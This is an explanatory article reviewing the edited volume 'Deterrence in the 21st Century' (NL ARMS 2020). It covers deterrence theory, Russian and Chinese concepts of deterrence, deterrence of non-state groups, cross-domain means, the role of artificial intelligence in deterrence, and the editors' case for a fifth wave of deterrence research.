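# Osinga and Sweijs's "Deterrence in the 21st Century" (NL ARMS 2020): its argument and reception

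## What is the book, and what question did its editors set out to answer?

*Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021) is an open-access collection of 26 chapters on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. Deterrence became the central idea of Western strategy during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Governments have since tried it against terrorists, hackers and most other new threats, with mixed results. The book examines how well the old theory still applies.

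Frans Osinga and Tim Sweijs edited the volume as the 2020 issue of the Netherlands Defence Academy's yearbook, the *Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies* (NL ARMS). Osinga, an air commodore and former F-16 pilot, chaired the academy's War Studies Department and held a special chair in war studies at Leiden University. Sweijs was director of research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, and a research fellow at the academy. They intended the book for practitioners as well as scholars; HCSS announced that it would give theorists food for thought and professionals "concrete levers".

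The contributors met for an authors' workshop at the academy, in the Castle of Breda, from 9 to 11 February 2020. Three of the chapters had already appeared as separate papers. The electronic edition came out on 3 December 2020 and the hardcover a day later, although the copyright year is 2021. On 28 January 2021 Osinga handed a copy to the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, at what the publisher, T.M.C. Asser Press, called a small-scale event.

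Lawrence Freedman, professor of war studies at King's College London, wrote the "Introduction," a short history of deterrence strategy and research. The editors, Osinga and Sweijs, frame the book in the Preface and present their findings in chapter 26.

The book has six parts, the last of which is that concluding chapter. Part one covers the familiar concepts, including conventional and nuclear deterrence, and ends with cross-domain deterrence. This means using threats or measures in one domain, such as the economy, to deter acts in another, such as cyberspace. Part two covers Russia, China, Japan, India and Pakistan, and Iran. Part three deals mainly with non-state actors such as insurgents, and part four with newer instruments and domains: sanctions, societal resilience, cyber operations and artificial intelligence. Part five is about rationality, psychology, emotions and law.

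### How deterrence is supposed to work

In Freedman's description, A deters B by convincing B that the likely costs of an action exceed whatever B hopes to gain from it. Karl Mueller, a RAND Corporation researcher who wrote the chapter on conventional deterrence, distinguishes this from brute force, such as destroying an enemy's army before it can move, because a deterred opponent could still attack but chooses not to.

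Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent do something, or stop something it has begun. A defender that reacts too late may need compellence where deterrence would once have been enough. Freedman points out that if B has already seized the territory, A has nothing left to deter. A now has to get B out, while B deters A from trying.

Threats can deter in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to achieve its aim, for instance by putting enough troops on a border to stop an invasion. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to harm the attacker after the act, for instance through economic sanctions or, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker is unlikely to misread troops in its way, but it can convince itself that the defender won't carry out a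 threatened punishment.

The following illustration does not come from the book. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 if its attack succeeds, puts the chance of success at 0.6, and expects to lose 4 whether it succeeds or not. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. If the status quo is worth 0 to the attacker, it attacks. The table shows what happens as the numbers change.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost | Value of attacking | Value of the status quo | Result |
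|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrent | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Attacks |
| Denial | 0.3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Holds back |
| Punishment | 0.6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | Holds back |
| Denial alone, bad status quo | 0.3 | 4 | −1 | −3 | Attacks |
| Punishment alone, bad status quo | 0.6 | 7 | −1 | −3 | Attacks |
| Both together, bad status quo | 0.3 | 7 | −4 | −3 | Holds back |

Either kind of threat is enough to deter the attacker if the status quo is worth 0 to it, but neither is enough if the status quo is worth −3. In the second case, the attacker expects to lose by attacking but attacks anyway because it expects to lose more by doing nothing.

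Mueller insists that for deterrence to work, war must look worse than the alternatives, and that making it look costly or risky may not be enough. His standard example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war because their other options looked worse. Freedman's formula, taken literally, misses such cases, because when the status quo is bad, deterrence can fail even if the expected costs of attacking exceed the expected gains.

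A defender can deter this attacker by combining the threats, as in the last row, or by making the status quo more acceptable. If concessions or reassurance raise the status quo from −3 back to 0, either threat works alone again. Mueller notes that some scholars have called such measures "positive deterrence", a label that never caught on, and says a good strategist has to take them into account whatever they are called. Mazarr prefers to treat threats as one part of a broader effort at dissuasion, and thinks successful dissuasion almost always includes some reassurance.

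Mazarr also warns that threats can bring on the war they are meant to prevent. In the illustration, suppose the threat of punishment is deterring the opponent, for whom an attack is worth −1 and the status quo 0. The defender builds up its forces further to be safe, which raises the opponent's expected losses from attacking from 7 to 8 and lowers the value of an attack to −2. But if the build-up convinces the opponent that the defender is preparing to strike first, the value of the status quo may drop to −3, and the opponent attacks because −2 is the better outcome.

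All these values are the attacker's estimates. If new brigades cut the true chance of success to 0.3 but the attacker still believes it is 0.6, they add nothing to deterrence, even if they prove useful once fighting starts. Mazarr therefore concludes that deterrence is primarily "an effort to shape the thinking of a potential aggressor". A defender should start from what the opponent wants and fears, and then ask which threats or assurances would change its mind. This is hard because a defender can count its own brigades far more easily than it can learn what a foreign leadership believes.

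### The two articles behind the Preface

Osinga and Sweijs build their case for another book on deterrence from two earlier articles. The first, by Patrick Morgan in 2012, reviewed deterrence in theory and practice. As the editors summarise it, Morgan found relations among the leading powers fairly cooperative and largely free of deep security fears. As a result, deterrence had gone from a foundation of security strategy to a "tactical resource", and most nuclear powers kept their weapons mainly as a hedge in case serious conflict returned.

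The editors also say that Morgan named weak, failed and rogue states, along with non-state actors, as the main remaining threats and concluded that these made deterrence harder. This reading is slightly loose, because Morgan listed these threats while reporting other people's case that deterrence was outmoded, and rejected part of that case. Morgan thought deterrence had become difficult chiefly because it had returned to its ordinary role, in which threats are less terrifying than nuclear ones and harder to make credible.

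Morgan did leave a useful list of topics. He wrote that thinking about deterring terrorists had advanced and work on cyberspace was growing quickly, but scholars still paid too little attention to arms control and to the political and normative side of deterrence. They also understood too little about collective deterrence, in which a group of states makes the threat, and extended deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent attacks on its allies. Osinga and Sweijs say the themes they chose mirror many of these topics.

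They keep less of Morgan's picture of the world. Two years after the article came out, they write, the geopolitical context changed so much that it invalidated some of Morgan's remarks about peaceful conditions. The Preface does not tie this to a particular event, but the academy's dean, Patrick Oonincx, does so in the foreword: Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 moved deterrence between states back to centre stage. (Morgan had in fact urged governments to hedge against a return of great-power rivalry.)

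By 2020 the editors saw states giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence plans and using military cyber capabilities far more often. Long-range missiles and unmanned systems were spreading, and arms control between the leading powers was breaking down. Many states had turned to hybrid threats, which are coordinated hostile acts that stop short of open war, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic pressure. Citing a 2019 report that Sweijs co-wrote, the editors add that the number of civil conflicts fought partly through outside powers' proxies had risen fivefold in two decades.

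The second article, published by Jeffrey Knopf in 2010, gave the editors a way to place new research in the history of the field. Knopf distinguished four waves of research, each roughly a period with a shared strategic problem and a dominant method.

The first wave came after the Second World War, when scholars had to work out what the atom bomb meant for strategy. The second, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, relied on deduction and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Glenn Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment comes from this period, as does Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", a model of war growing in steps that the two sides might partly control.

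Researchers in the third wave, which began in the 1960s and took off in the 1970s, tested these theories against statistics and historical cases. Many of the case studies cast doubt on the assumption that leaders calculate rationally, and scholars used psychology and research on decision-making to explain how leaders actually behaved. Researchers had far more evidence once they looked beyond nuclear weapons. Freedman notes that explicit nuclear threats were rare, whereas examples of conventional deterrence go back well into history.

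The fourth wave followed the end of the Cold War and dealt with asymmetric deterrence, or how a strong state deters a so-called rogue state or, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a terrorist group. Scholars reassessed ideas about credibility and reputation in light of Western confrontations with Slobodan Milosevic, Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. Their studies suggested that conventional threats over limited interests work in a more complex and changeable way than the first two waves had assumed. In *The Fourth Wave in Deterrence Theory*, an early conference version of the article, Knopf (2008) judged the new research favourably but wanted more work on the trade-offs involved in following its advice.

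A new problem set off the first and fourth waves, while the second and third stand out mostly for their methods. Osinga and Sweijs say the waves reflect partly the strategic issues of the day and partly the field's methods. But this leaves it unclear whether a fifth wave would require a new problem, a new method, or both.

### Freedman's caution and the editors' question

Freedman is wary of expecting too much of deterrence. The Cold War, he writes, "flattered deterrence". In Europe, two large alliances faced each other for decades, with few obvious flashpoints once they had settled the status of Berlin. He borrows Morgan's older distinction between immediate deterrence, in which A has to act at once to head off a likely attack, and general deterrence, in which the hostility persists but B no longer seriously considers attacking. Europe moved from immediate to general deterrence, and deterrence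 came to look easier than it is.

The distinction between general and immediate deterrence also makes it harder to collect evidence. Much of the empirical literature studies immediate crises, in which deterrence is by definition barely working. When general deterrence succeeds, there is no attack, and it is hard to show that a threat was the reason because the adversary may never have meant to attack.

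Freedman writes that after the Cold War, governments stopped using deterrence to solve one big problem and began using it for many small ones, without much confidence that it would solve any of them. Citing Knopf, he calls this fourth-generation deterrence and finds that it lacks the theoretical coherence of what came before. He stresses that the Cold War questions about American alliances and nuclear weapons came up again when great-power conflict returned, with Russia in Ukraine and Syria and with China in the Asia-Pacific.

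He warns, based on this history, that deterrence works less well as doubts grow about where the red lines are, how much a violation matters, or whether anyone will respond. It works best when unambiguous, long-established red lines protect vital interests and are backed by clear messages and known capabilities. It is hardest when governments hastily put together threats for one-off situations while people at home argue openly about whether to carry them out. Punishing covert or cyber operations is also difficult because the defender must first identify who was responsible.

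Mazarr agrees that clarity is valuable, and partly blames American vagueness for the failures to deter the attacks on South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. But he adds that an explicit threat commits the defender to preparing for a war it may not want, and can raise tensions with a rival that may never have planned to attack.

Many of the cases that interest Osinga and Sweijs lack the conditions Freedman lists. In their Preface, the editors ask whether a fifth wave of deterrence theory is emerging, in the West and elsewhere, to deal with the strategic problems of the day, although they also describe their volume as a contribution to a "nascent" fifth-wave literature. They also ask what effective deterrence looks like in the twenty-first century, a practical question that such a theory would have to answer. The term "fifth wave" was in use before their book appeared; Rühle (2020), in *In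 Defense of Deterrence*, had complained that research under that label stretched the concept "beyond recognition".

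## How do the editors think deterrence must adapt to new actors, domains and technologies?

In the concluding chapter, Osinga and Sweijs argue that governments still need deterrence but can't rely on threats alone, and must tailor it to each opponent more closely than Cold War theorists did. They point to sensors and algorithms that weaken mutually assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can strike first without being destroyed in return. They also point to rivals who don't separate war from peace in their own thinking about deterrence.

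### Russian and Chinese concepts

The editors think two habits of Western theorists are misleading when the opponent is Russia or China. These theorists separate deterrence from compellence and usually treat deterrence as reactive, whereas a government that wants to compel has to take the initiative. They also tend to associate deterrence with the period before a war.

The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means holding back something that is moving or about to burst out, such as a horse or tears. Dmitry Adamsky, a professor at IDC Herzliya in Israel, explains that Russian strategists use it for threats, sometimes backed by limited force, that preserve or change the status quo. They also use it for efforts to stop a war from escalating. This usage reflects a view of strategy as permanent struggle, in which peace and war differ only in intensity.

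The concept emerged after the Soviet collapse, when Russia's conventional forces were so inferior to the West's that its leaders turned to tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. Soviet strategists had refused to study limited nuclear war, so Russian officers had no theory for this and borrowed Western terms, giving them new meanings. As Russia rebuilt its forces in the 2000s, it added precision weapons and information operations. Since about 2014 it has combined all of these under the name "strategic deterrence", though Adamsky thinks "cross-domain coercion" might describe it better.

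The Chinese term *weishe* is similarly broad. Dean Cheng, of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, quotes a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that defines a strategy of *weishe* as displaying or threatening armed power "in order to compel an opponent to submit". The term covers both making an opponent drop a plan and making it do something it would rather not do. Cheng adds that American officials often treat deterrence as a goal, such as deterring attacks in space, while Chinese writers treat it as a means to a political end, such as getting Taiwan to abandon efforts at independence.

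A Chinese text on missile campaigns sets out a "deterrence ladder" with seven rungs. The first is showing nuclear missiles in the media, and later rungs include raising readiness and then firing test missiles near an adversary's forces. On the last rung, China announces that it has lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons. A Western government might conclude that deterrence had failed if a missile landed near its ships, while Chinese planners believed they were still practising it.

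The editors warn against mirror imaging, or assuming that an opponent reasons with one's own concepts. Adamsky gives the example of Russia, where the Kremlin fears political subversion so much that it might respond to it, real or imagined, with conventional or even nuclear force. Western governments, which don't see subversion as worth a war, could mistake Russian warnings for a bluff.

Part of the difference is only vocabulary. Western strategists use "coercion" to cover both deterrence and compellence, and Adamsky and Cheng both call it the closest match. Adamsky also finds that Russian officials still use the terms loosely, and that "strategic deterrence" is broad enough to fit almost any definition. Knowing the right word therefore does little to help a Western government understand the purpose of a particular Russian move. It still has to find out what the Russian leadership wants and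 fears, as Mazarr recommends for any opponent.

### Deterring groups that keep attacking

Cold War theorists thought mainly about preventing a nuclear strike or a large invasion, where a single failure would be a catastrophe. They judged deterrence by an absolute standard, under which one attack means failure. They also assumed an opponent with a government to communicate with and territory to threaten. But a terrorist group may offer few targets, consist of nearly independent cells, and have no leader with whom a state can communicate.

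The editors take their main alternative from the chapter on Israel by Eitan Shamir, of Bar-Ilan University. Israel practises restrictive deterrence against Hamas and Hezbollah, meaning it tries to limit attacks but doesn't expect to prevent them all. The idea owes more to criminology than to nuclear strategy, since laws can deter crime without preventing all of it. Israel combines defences that make attacks less likely to succeed with threats against states that sponsor the groups. When a group exceeds the level of violence Israel will accept, Israel strikes it to restore the limit and wear down the group's capabilities.

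In cumulative deterrence, a single strike may change little, but the defender responds to specific acts repeatedly, and sometimes disproportionately, so that the opponent learns over time what to expect. Tim Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik, a doctoral researcher at Masaryk University, note that the defender must accept some attacks to prevent others. They think the approach suits frequent, ambiguous and less damaging acts better than it suits a nuclear threat.

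Repeated force used to be a sign that deterrence had failed, but it now counts as part of deterrence, which makes its success harder to judge. To use invented figures, suppose a group fires 40 rockets a month, Israel bombs it, and the number falls to 10. Deterrence failed in both periods by the absolute standard, but the reprisal worked by the restrictive one. Yet if the bombing destroyed three-quarters of the group's launchers, the group may be as willing to fire as before. In Mueller's terms that is brute force, and the group will return to its earlier rate of fire once it has rearmed.

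The editors acknowledge that the boundary between deterrence and brute force is fluid, and argue that symbolic uses of force need not mean deterrence has failed. But unless the defender says beforehand what level of attacks would count as failure, almost any outcome fits the theory, because a rise in attacks can be taken to show that another strike is due and a fall that the last one worked. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, came after years of Israeli reprisals meant to maintain deterrence. Analysts who assume that each reprisal serves this purpose can wrongly conclude from a quiet border that the opponent has been deterred.

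States fighting or policing such groups usually have to influence several audiences at once. In the chapter on peace operations, Peter Viggo Jakobsen distinguishes the fighters from the allies who supply them, the supporters who shield them in international institutions, and the bystanders who do nothing. He recommends a credible threat with a deadline, a promise that compliance won't bring further demands, and some reward for complying. The promise matters because a group that expects new demands whatever it does has no reason to give way. The editors conclude that a peace force must tailor its threats to each actor and supplement them with persuasion and inducements.

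### Five means across domains

Hybrid threats create a different problem, because an attacker can choose a domain in which the defender has no good reply in kind. Cold War governments already practised cross-domain deterrence by combining different armed forces with diplomatic and economic pressure. Sweijs and Zilincik acknowledge this but argue that recent writers have added to the idea. Some have worked on practical matters, such as identifying the attacker and choosing a proportionate reply in another domain. Others have gone beyond denial and punishment, the two classic kinds of threat.

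The editors list three additions. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb an attack and recover, which reduces what the attacker gains. Deterrence by entanglement occurs when a potential attacker holds back because it would hurt itself by harming a state it depends on. Deterrence by delegitimisation arises from norms, moral conviction or fear of condemnation.

The table applies the five means to the earlier example. The attacker expects a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and a loss of 4 either way, so attacking is worth 2, compared with 0 for the status quo. The numbers are again not from the book.

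| Means | Example | What changes | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Better network security | Chance of success falls to 0.3 | −1 |
| Resilience | Quick recovery from the attack | Gain from success falls to 5 | −1 |
| Punishment | Economic sanctions | Cost rises to 7 | −1 |
| Entanglement | Damage to satellites that the attacker's own trade needs | Cost rises to 7 | −1 |
| Delegitimisation | Loss of international standing | Cost rises to 7 | −1 |

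The last three rows have the same effect on the sum but place different demands on the defender. Sanctions deter only if the attacker believes the defender will impose them. Entanglement avoids this problem because an attacker that wrecks its own trade suffers whatever the defender does, but it fails if the attacker cares more about territory than trade. Delegitimisation works only if the attacker values its reputation or shares the norm. It also takes time. Sweijs and Zilincik point out that the stigma attached to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons developed over decades.

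The concept of denial has broadened as well. Older theorists associated it with defensive measures, but some writers now include attacks on an opponent's means of attacking, and American cyber forces "defend forward" on this principle. The difficulty, as with Israel's strikes, is that an opponent may still want to attack after losing the means to do so.

Sweijs and Zilincik ask whether a concept this broad is still deterrence. They propose "dissuasion" as the umbrella term for all five means together with assurance, so that it covers rewards as well as threats. With the new label, a government can use the whole range without calling trade or public trust a threat. Glenn Snyder had already defined deterrence in 1961 as "the power to dissuade" and allowed for promised rewards. Within weeks of the book's publication, Sweijs, Zilincik and colleagues followed this up in *A Framework for Cross-Domain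 Strategies Against Hybrid Threats* (2021), which places deterrence within a wider framework of strategies and has a section headed "Beyond Deterrence as a Catch-All Term".

The editors are less sure what to recommend for cyberspace, where scholars disagree about whether deterrence is possible. One group thinks it works much as it does with conventional weapons. Another thinks cyberspace is different enough to need its own theory. Sceptics reply that too many actors have the tools, attacks are too frequent and retaliation is too unlikely for deterrence to work. Some scholars add that cyberattacks usually do limited, repairable damage, so threatening one does little to deter an opponent.

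Some of the confusion comes from the term "cyber deterrence" itself. Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets, both of ETH Zurich, show that it can mean using cyber weapons to deter a military attack, using military force to deter a cyberattack, or using cyber weapons to deter a cyberattack. A scholar could consistently believe in one of these and reject another. Scholars can't yet settle the dispute with evidence, because politically motivated cyberattacks with strategic effects are few and most of the documents are secret.

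The United States has partly avoided the question through "persistent engagement", in which its forces constantly track and disrupt opponents instead of waiting to retaliate. The editors say this stretches deterrence beyond its usual meaning. European governments find the approach too aggressive, and most lack the forces for it, so Soesanto and Smeets expect them to look for other concepts.

### Artificial intelligence

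Most deterrence theory concerns human leaders who have some time to weigh a threat and some idea of the forces behind it. Alex Wilner and Casey Babb, of Carleton University, ask what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) gathers intelligence, advises leaders and perhaps controls some weapons. They call their chapter "an exercise in structured speculation".

Wilner and Babb start with estimates of cost and benefit. If AI can detect preparations for an attack in huge amounts of data, a defender can move first to block it. An opponent that expects its plans to be discovered may stop making them. Wilner and Babb call the ability to foresee and forestall an opponent's next move "hyper-coercion".

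AI could also make a threat more credible, because a government that can send machines on a suicide mission risks fewer lives by carrying out the threat. But Wilner and Babb cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that a state that risks little also shows little resolve. Soldiers stationed on an ally's border signal more commitment than drones do, partly because their government would find it hard to ignore their deaths.

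The effect on offence and defence is just as uncertain. Thousands of cheap drones acting together could overwhelm an expensive ship or aircraft, which would favour attackers and threats of punishment. Better missile and network defences would strengthen deterrence by denial. Wilner and Babb report both possibilities but rely on the view that speed and precision will favour the offence overall.

Their gravest example, from workshops that RAND held in 2017, concerns nuclear weapons. If an enemy can find and destroy 70 of a state's 100 launchers (the figures are again invented), the remaining 30 can retaliate. If AI raises the number destroyed to 95, only five survive, and the state would need 600 launchers to expect 30 survivors at the same rate. It could build them, or plan to fire early in a crisis before losing its weapons. The state's belief that the enemy has this ability is enough to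 create the danger, even if the belief is false.

When both sides use AI, each system reacts quickly to the other, so a plan that looks good now may soon be useless. This adds pressure on leaders to act before the opportunity closes. If one side gains an advantage by letting machines decide, the other may feel obliged to do the same.

Machines reacting to each other could also start a conflict that neither government wants, because a small error could set off a chain of military responses too fast for anyone to stop. Wilner and Babb compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They also describe a fictional scenario by Matthew Price and colleagues in which AI triggers a two-hour war between the United States and China that ends in a nuclear exchange. The scenario illustrates how such a war could happen and does not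 estimate its likelihood.

Opponents may misjudge each other's AI before any crisis begins. A state can parade its missiles, but showing a rival its best algorithm would give the advantage away. An algorithm the rival underestimates adds little to deterrence, like the unnoticed brigades in the earlier example.

Roy Lindelauf, of the Netherlands Defence Academy, is more hopeful about calculation. Critics had argued that game theory fails to describe how leaders behave in nuclear crises. Lindelauf replies that game theory prescribes what a player should do, and can protect leaders from errors of judgement.

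In one of Lindelauf's examples, police watch one of two sites where smugglers land drugs. Site A receives two kilos per delivery and site B receives one. If the police watch A with probability *q*, they expect to seize 2*q* kilos when the smugglers use A and 1 − *q* when they use B. The smugglers will pick the site with the smaller expected seizure, so the police do best by making the two equal. That gives *q* = 1/3 and an average seizure of two-thirds of a kilo. The police should watch site B twice as often as site A, choosing at random each day so that the smugglers can't predict them.

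Since programmers can turn such rules into software, Lindelauf expects game theory to matter more as algorithms enter nuclear decision-making. Algorithms could rank targets or guide systems such as Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, which has to operate alone for long periods. They would also create new weaknesses, because an attacker could corrupt the data they learn from. Because some command and sensor networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a cyberattack aimed at conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

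The police example works because everyone knows what each delivery is worth. In a nuclear crisis, neither side knows how much the other values its reputation or a piece of territory, and an algorithm needs those values to calculate anything. Lindelauf discusses a simple model that wrongly predicts instability between equal nuclear powers, and says that changing the payoffs resolves the problem. But the model's answer then depends on a human guess about the opponent. Wilner and Babb warn that if deterrence fails because leaders misunderstand an adversary, replacing their judgement with an opaque calculation could make failure more likely.

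The editors concluded that AI's role in deterrence still belonged to "the realm of speculation" and that the technology was immature. Seven months after the book came out, Wilner, Babb and Davis wrote in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (2021) that AI was already changing how policymakers approached deterrence. AI has since advanced so much that "immature" no longer describes it, and private companies have led the way, as Wilner and Babb expected. Lindelauf's expectation has held up less well in one respect, because today's leading language models learn largely from human writing and don't normally work out an equilibrium before giving advice. They may therefore repeat some of the errors that game theory was supposed to correct.

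Scholars still disagree about how much of existing deterrence theory applies. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* disagrees with Lindelauf, arguing that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once intelligent machines are involved. In *Cyber Threats to Nuclear Safety*, Kumar, Yim and colleagues use game theory, as Lindelauf does, to study a danger Lindelauf identified, cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. But a model of how a defender should act can't show whether a real opponent would be deterred.

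The observations in Wilner and Babb's chapter come from cases much easier than deterrence between states. In the Chinese city of Jinan, cameras that identified jaywalkers and displayed their details in public reportedly cut jaywalking by 90 per cent. The authorities could identify offenders and fine them without fear of retaliation, which states can rarely do to each other. Wilner's research on AI at European borders also suggests that people may move elsewhere or adapt.

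## Why do the editors say a fifth wave of deterrence theory has begun?

At the end of their concluding chapter, Osinga and Sweijs write that deterrence is experiencing "a true renaissance". Scholars are proposing new ways to deter different kinds of actors, and governments are trying them out quickly, much as in the late 1950s. Researchers have also begun to follow the old advice to study how a particular opponent sees its situation and tailor the threat accordingly. They take non-Western ideas about deterrence seriously, and many think threats need support from other kinds of influence.

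The editors then compare this research with Knopf's four waves. They find that scholars have moved beyond states and their nuclear and conventional forces, run fewer statistical tests, and borrow more from fields such as psychology and communication studies. Most now generalise from particular cases. They conclude that a fifth wave is "in fact emerging even if it is in its early stages". The editors set out all five waves in a table, condensed here.

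| Wave | Period | Central question | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1940s | How does the atomic bomb affect international stability? | Exploratory; nuclear weapons; great powers; two blocs |
| Second | 1950s–1960s | How can a state defend itself and pursue limited aims while controlling the horrors of nuclear war? | Deduction and game theory; nuclear and conventional forces; great powers; preserving the status quo; states treated as single rational actors |
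| Third | 1970s–1980s | What is the right balance between conventional and nuclear forces? | Psychology, historical cases and statistics; great powers |
| Fourth | 1990s–2000s | How can states deter non-state actors and rogue leaders? | Several disciplines; case studies; one dominant power; peacekeeping; links between deterrence and compellence |
| Fifth | 2010 onwards | How can states deter "composite challenges"? | Some exploratory work and some empirical; several disciplines; all actors and domains, civilian and military; several great powers; inside and outside war; aims beyond the status quo; new technologies |

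The concluding chapter doesn't define "composite challenges", but the text around its table makes the meaning fairly clear. More actors can now do harm, by more means and against more weak points, and it is often unclear who is responsible. An opponent can combine these means, so the defender has to deter their combined use.

Sander Ruben Aarten of the Netherlands Defence Academy gives an example in his chapter on India and Pakistan. Both countries declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, which in classical theory should have made conventional war less likely. But India still faced attacks by Pakistan-backed militants, and needed a response that would not provoke a nuclear one. It developed "cold start", a plan for quick, limited advances into Pakistan before Pakistani troops could take up defensive positions. Pakistan answered with "full spectrum deterrence", which links conventional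 and nuclear options at every level of fighting.

India's nuclear doctrine is massive retaliation, so if both governments followed their doctrines, a militant attack could end in an all-out nuclear exchange. Aarten thinks this hasn't happened because both are reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A scholar who studied only the militants or only the nuclear forces would miss how each side's plans at one level shape the other side's plans at the next.

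Deterring one kind of attack can also push an opponent towards another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyberattack is worth 2 to the opponent, a disinformation campaign 1, and doing nothing 0. If better network security cuts the value of the cyberattack to −1, the defender has deterred it, but the opponent turns to disinformation, which is still worth 1.

### What the editors count as new

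Scholars in the first three waves concentrated on great powers, and those in the fourth on non-state actors. Fifth-wave research covers both, often in the same case. Hassan Ahmadian and Payam Mohseni, for example, describe Iran's strategy as "forward deterrence". Iran relies on its own ballistic missiles and on partners near its adversaries' borders, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. Fourth-wave scholars asked how a state could deter a group like Hezbollah, but Iran uses Hezbollah to help deter its adversaries.

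The editors place all four earlier waves "outside of war" and the fifth both inside and outside it. They also say the fifth wave has a "non-status quo orientation", a phrase they don't explain. The broad Russian and Chinese concepts of deterrence fit both descriptions.

The last two items on the list are multipolarity, meaning a world with several great powers, and new technologies. Each can make the other's effects worse. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, warns in the chapter on nuclear deterrence that missiles launched from the sea can hide the attacker's identity. A government with three nuclear enemies, rather than one, might then retaliate against the wrong country. Arbatov adds that hypersonic missiles leave less time to identify the attacker.

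The editors also think ideas now pass quickly between theory and practice, with governments trying out scholars' proposals and scholars turning what governments do into theory. After a missile shot down Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch government concentrated on bringing the victims home, establishing the facts and holding those responsible to account. Cees van Doorn and Theo Brinkel argue that this openness made Dutch society more resilient to Russian disinformation, and they use the case to develop the idea of resilience as a deterrent. But quick exchange doesn't show that an idea works, because a government can adopt it long before anyone has tested it.

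### The weaknesses they admit

The editors acknowledge that fifth-wave scholars, like their predecessors, rarely specify whether a threat is supposed to deter one leader, the group around that leader, or the state as a whole. Many authors recognize this problem but still write as if the state were a single person.

Tom Bijlsma's chapter explains prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. The editors suggest this may be why deterring an invasion is easier than making an army give up land it has taken. In another chapter, Samuel Zilincik and Isabelle Duyvesteyn report that fear tends to make people cautious, while anger makes them readier to take risks. The same threat might therefore restrain one leader and provoke another, and a researcher who treats "Moscow" as the decision-maker can't tell which to expect.

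Sometimes there is no decision-maker to deter. Maarten Rothman's chapter is about Russian efforts to deter democratic revolts in neighbouring countries. The target is a crowd that forms only during the revolt, so Moscow can't negotiate with it privately or warn it through diplomats.

The editors call the evidence for deterrence in particular domains "thin" and want more process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of a decision from documents, interviews and other evidence. They cite Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's work on the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. Researchers would need to study both sides to learn whether the defender sent a clear signal and whether the opponent understood it. Without such studies, they often can't tell whether the threat changed the opponent's mind. Van Doorn and Brinkel, for example, find that Russian accounts of the MH17 disaster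 gained little acceptance in Dutch society. This is evidence about Dutch opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone in Moscow expected less from the next campaign.

They also worry that scholars have stretched the concept to include compellence and suasion, a broad term for influencing others' choices. Rühle had made a similar complaint before the book appeared. The editors agree that governments need more than threats, but point out that a concept without clear limits is hard to test. Sanctions, the subject of Francesco Giumelli's chapter, are an example. If a government stops buying missile parts after other states impose sanctions, it may have given in to pressure or run out of money. The sanctions may also have deterred a third country that was watching. A researcher who calls all of this deterrence will count many successes but won't learn which mechanism produced them.

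Finally, the editors fear that strategists know too little about the technical side of the newer domains. Threatening to shut down an enemy's power grid is useless as a deterrent if breaking into the grid takes months and a routine software update can block access. The editors warn that theory could become "not only hollow but also meaningless" if strategists and technical experts drift further apart.

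### Neither progressive nor degenerative

The editors use the ideas of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, to judge the field as a whole. Lakatos assessed research programmes, each a series of theories with the same central claims. He thought that when a prediction failed, scientists could keep those claims and change the supporting assumptions instead.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new and unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or their new predictions turn out false. Lakatos's example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would reappear. His example of failure was Marxism, whose supporters explained away their failed predictions.

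Osinga and Sweijs call deterrence research "neither progressive nor degenerative". Lakatos's definition doesn't strictly allow that answer, because he called a programme "degenerating if it is not" progressive. The editors don't point to any surprising prediction that came true, so by this definition they should have called the research degenerating. But Lakatos also thought that a programme's scientific standing was a matter of degree and could change over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The editors seem to mean that it is too early to tell. They describe the field as blossoming but say it risks staying "on the surface" if scholars keep proposing concepts without specifying how they work and checking them against evidence.

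Parts of the field already resemble what Lakatos criticised. Cumulative deterrence, for example, predicts nothing if its supporters can treat both a rise and a fall in attacks as evidence for it. A progressive theory would have to make predictions that could more easily prove wrong. A scholar of entanglement could name in advance the states whose growing dependence on a satellite network should make them stop interfering with it. Even a correct prediction would be weak evidence for the theory if anyone would expect the same result from better satellite security.

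The editors propose that scholars start with in-depth case studies, then compare cases and perhaps move on to larger samples. The case studies should replace general maxims such as "signal consistently" with findings about what works in particular circumstances. This order is sensible because statisticians need a reliable way to recognise a deterrence success before they can count successes.

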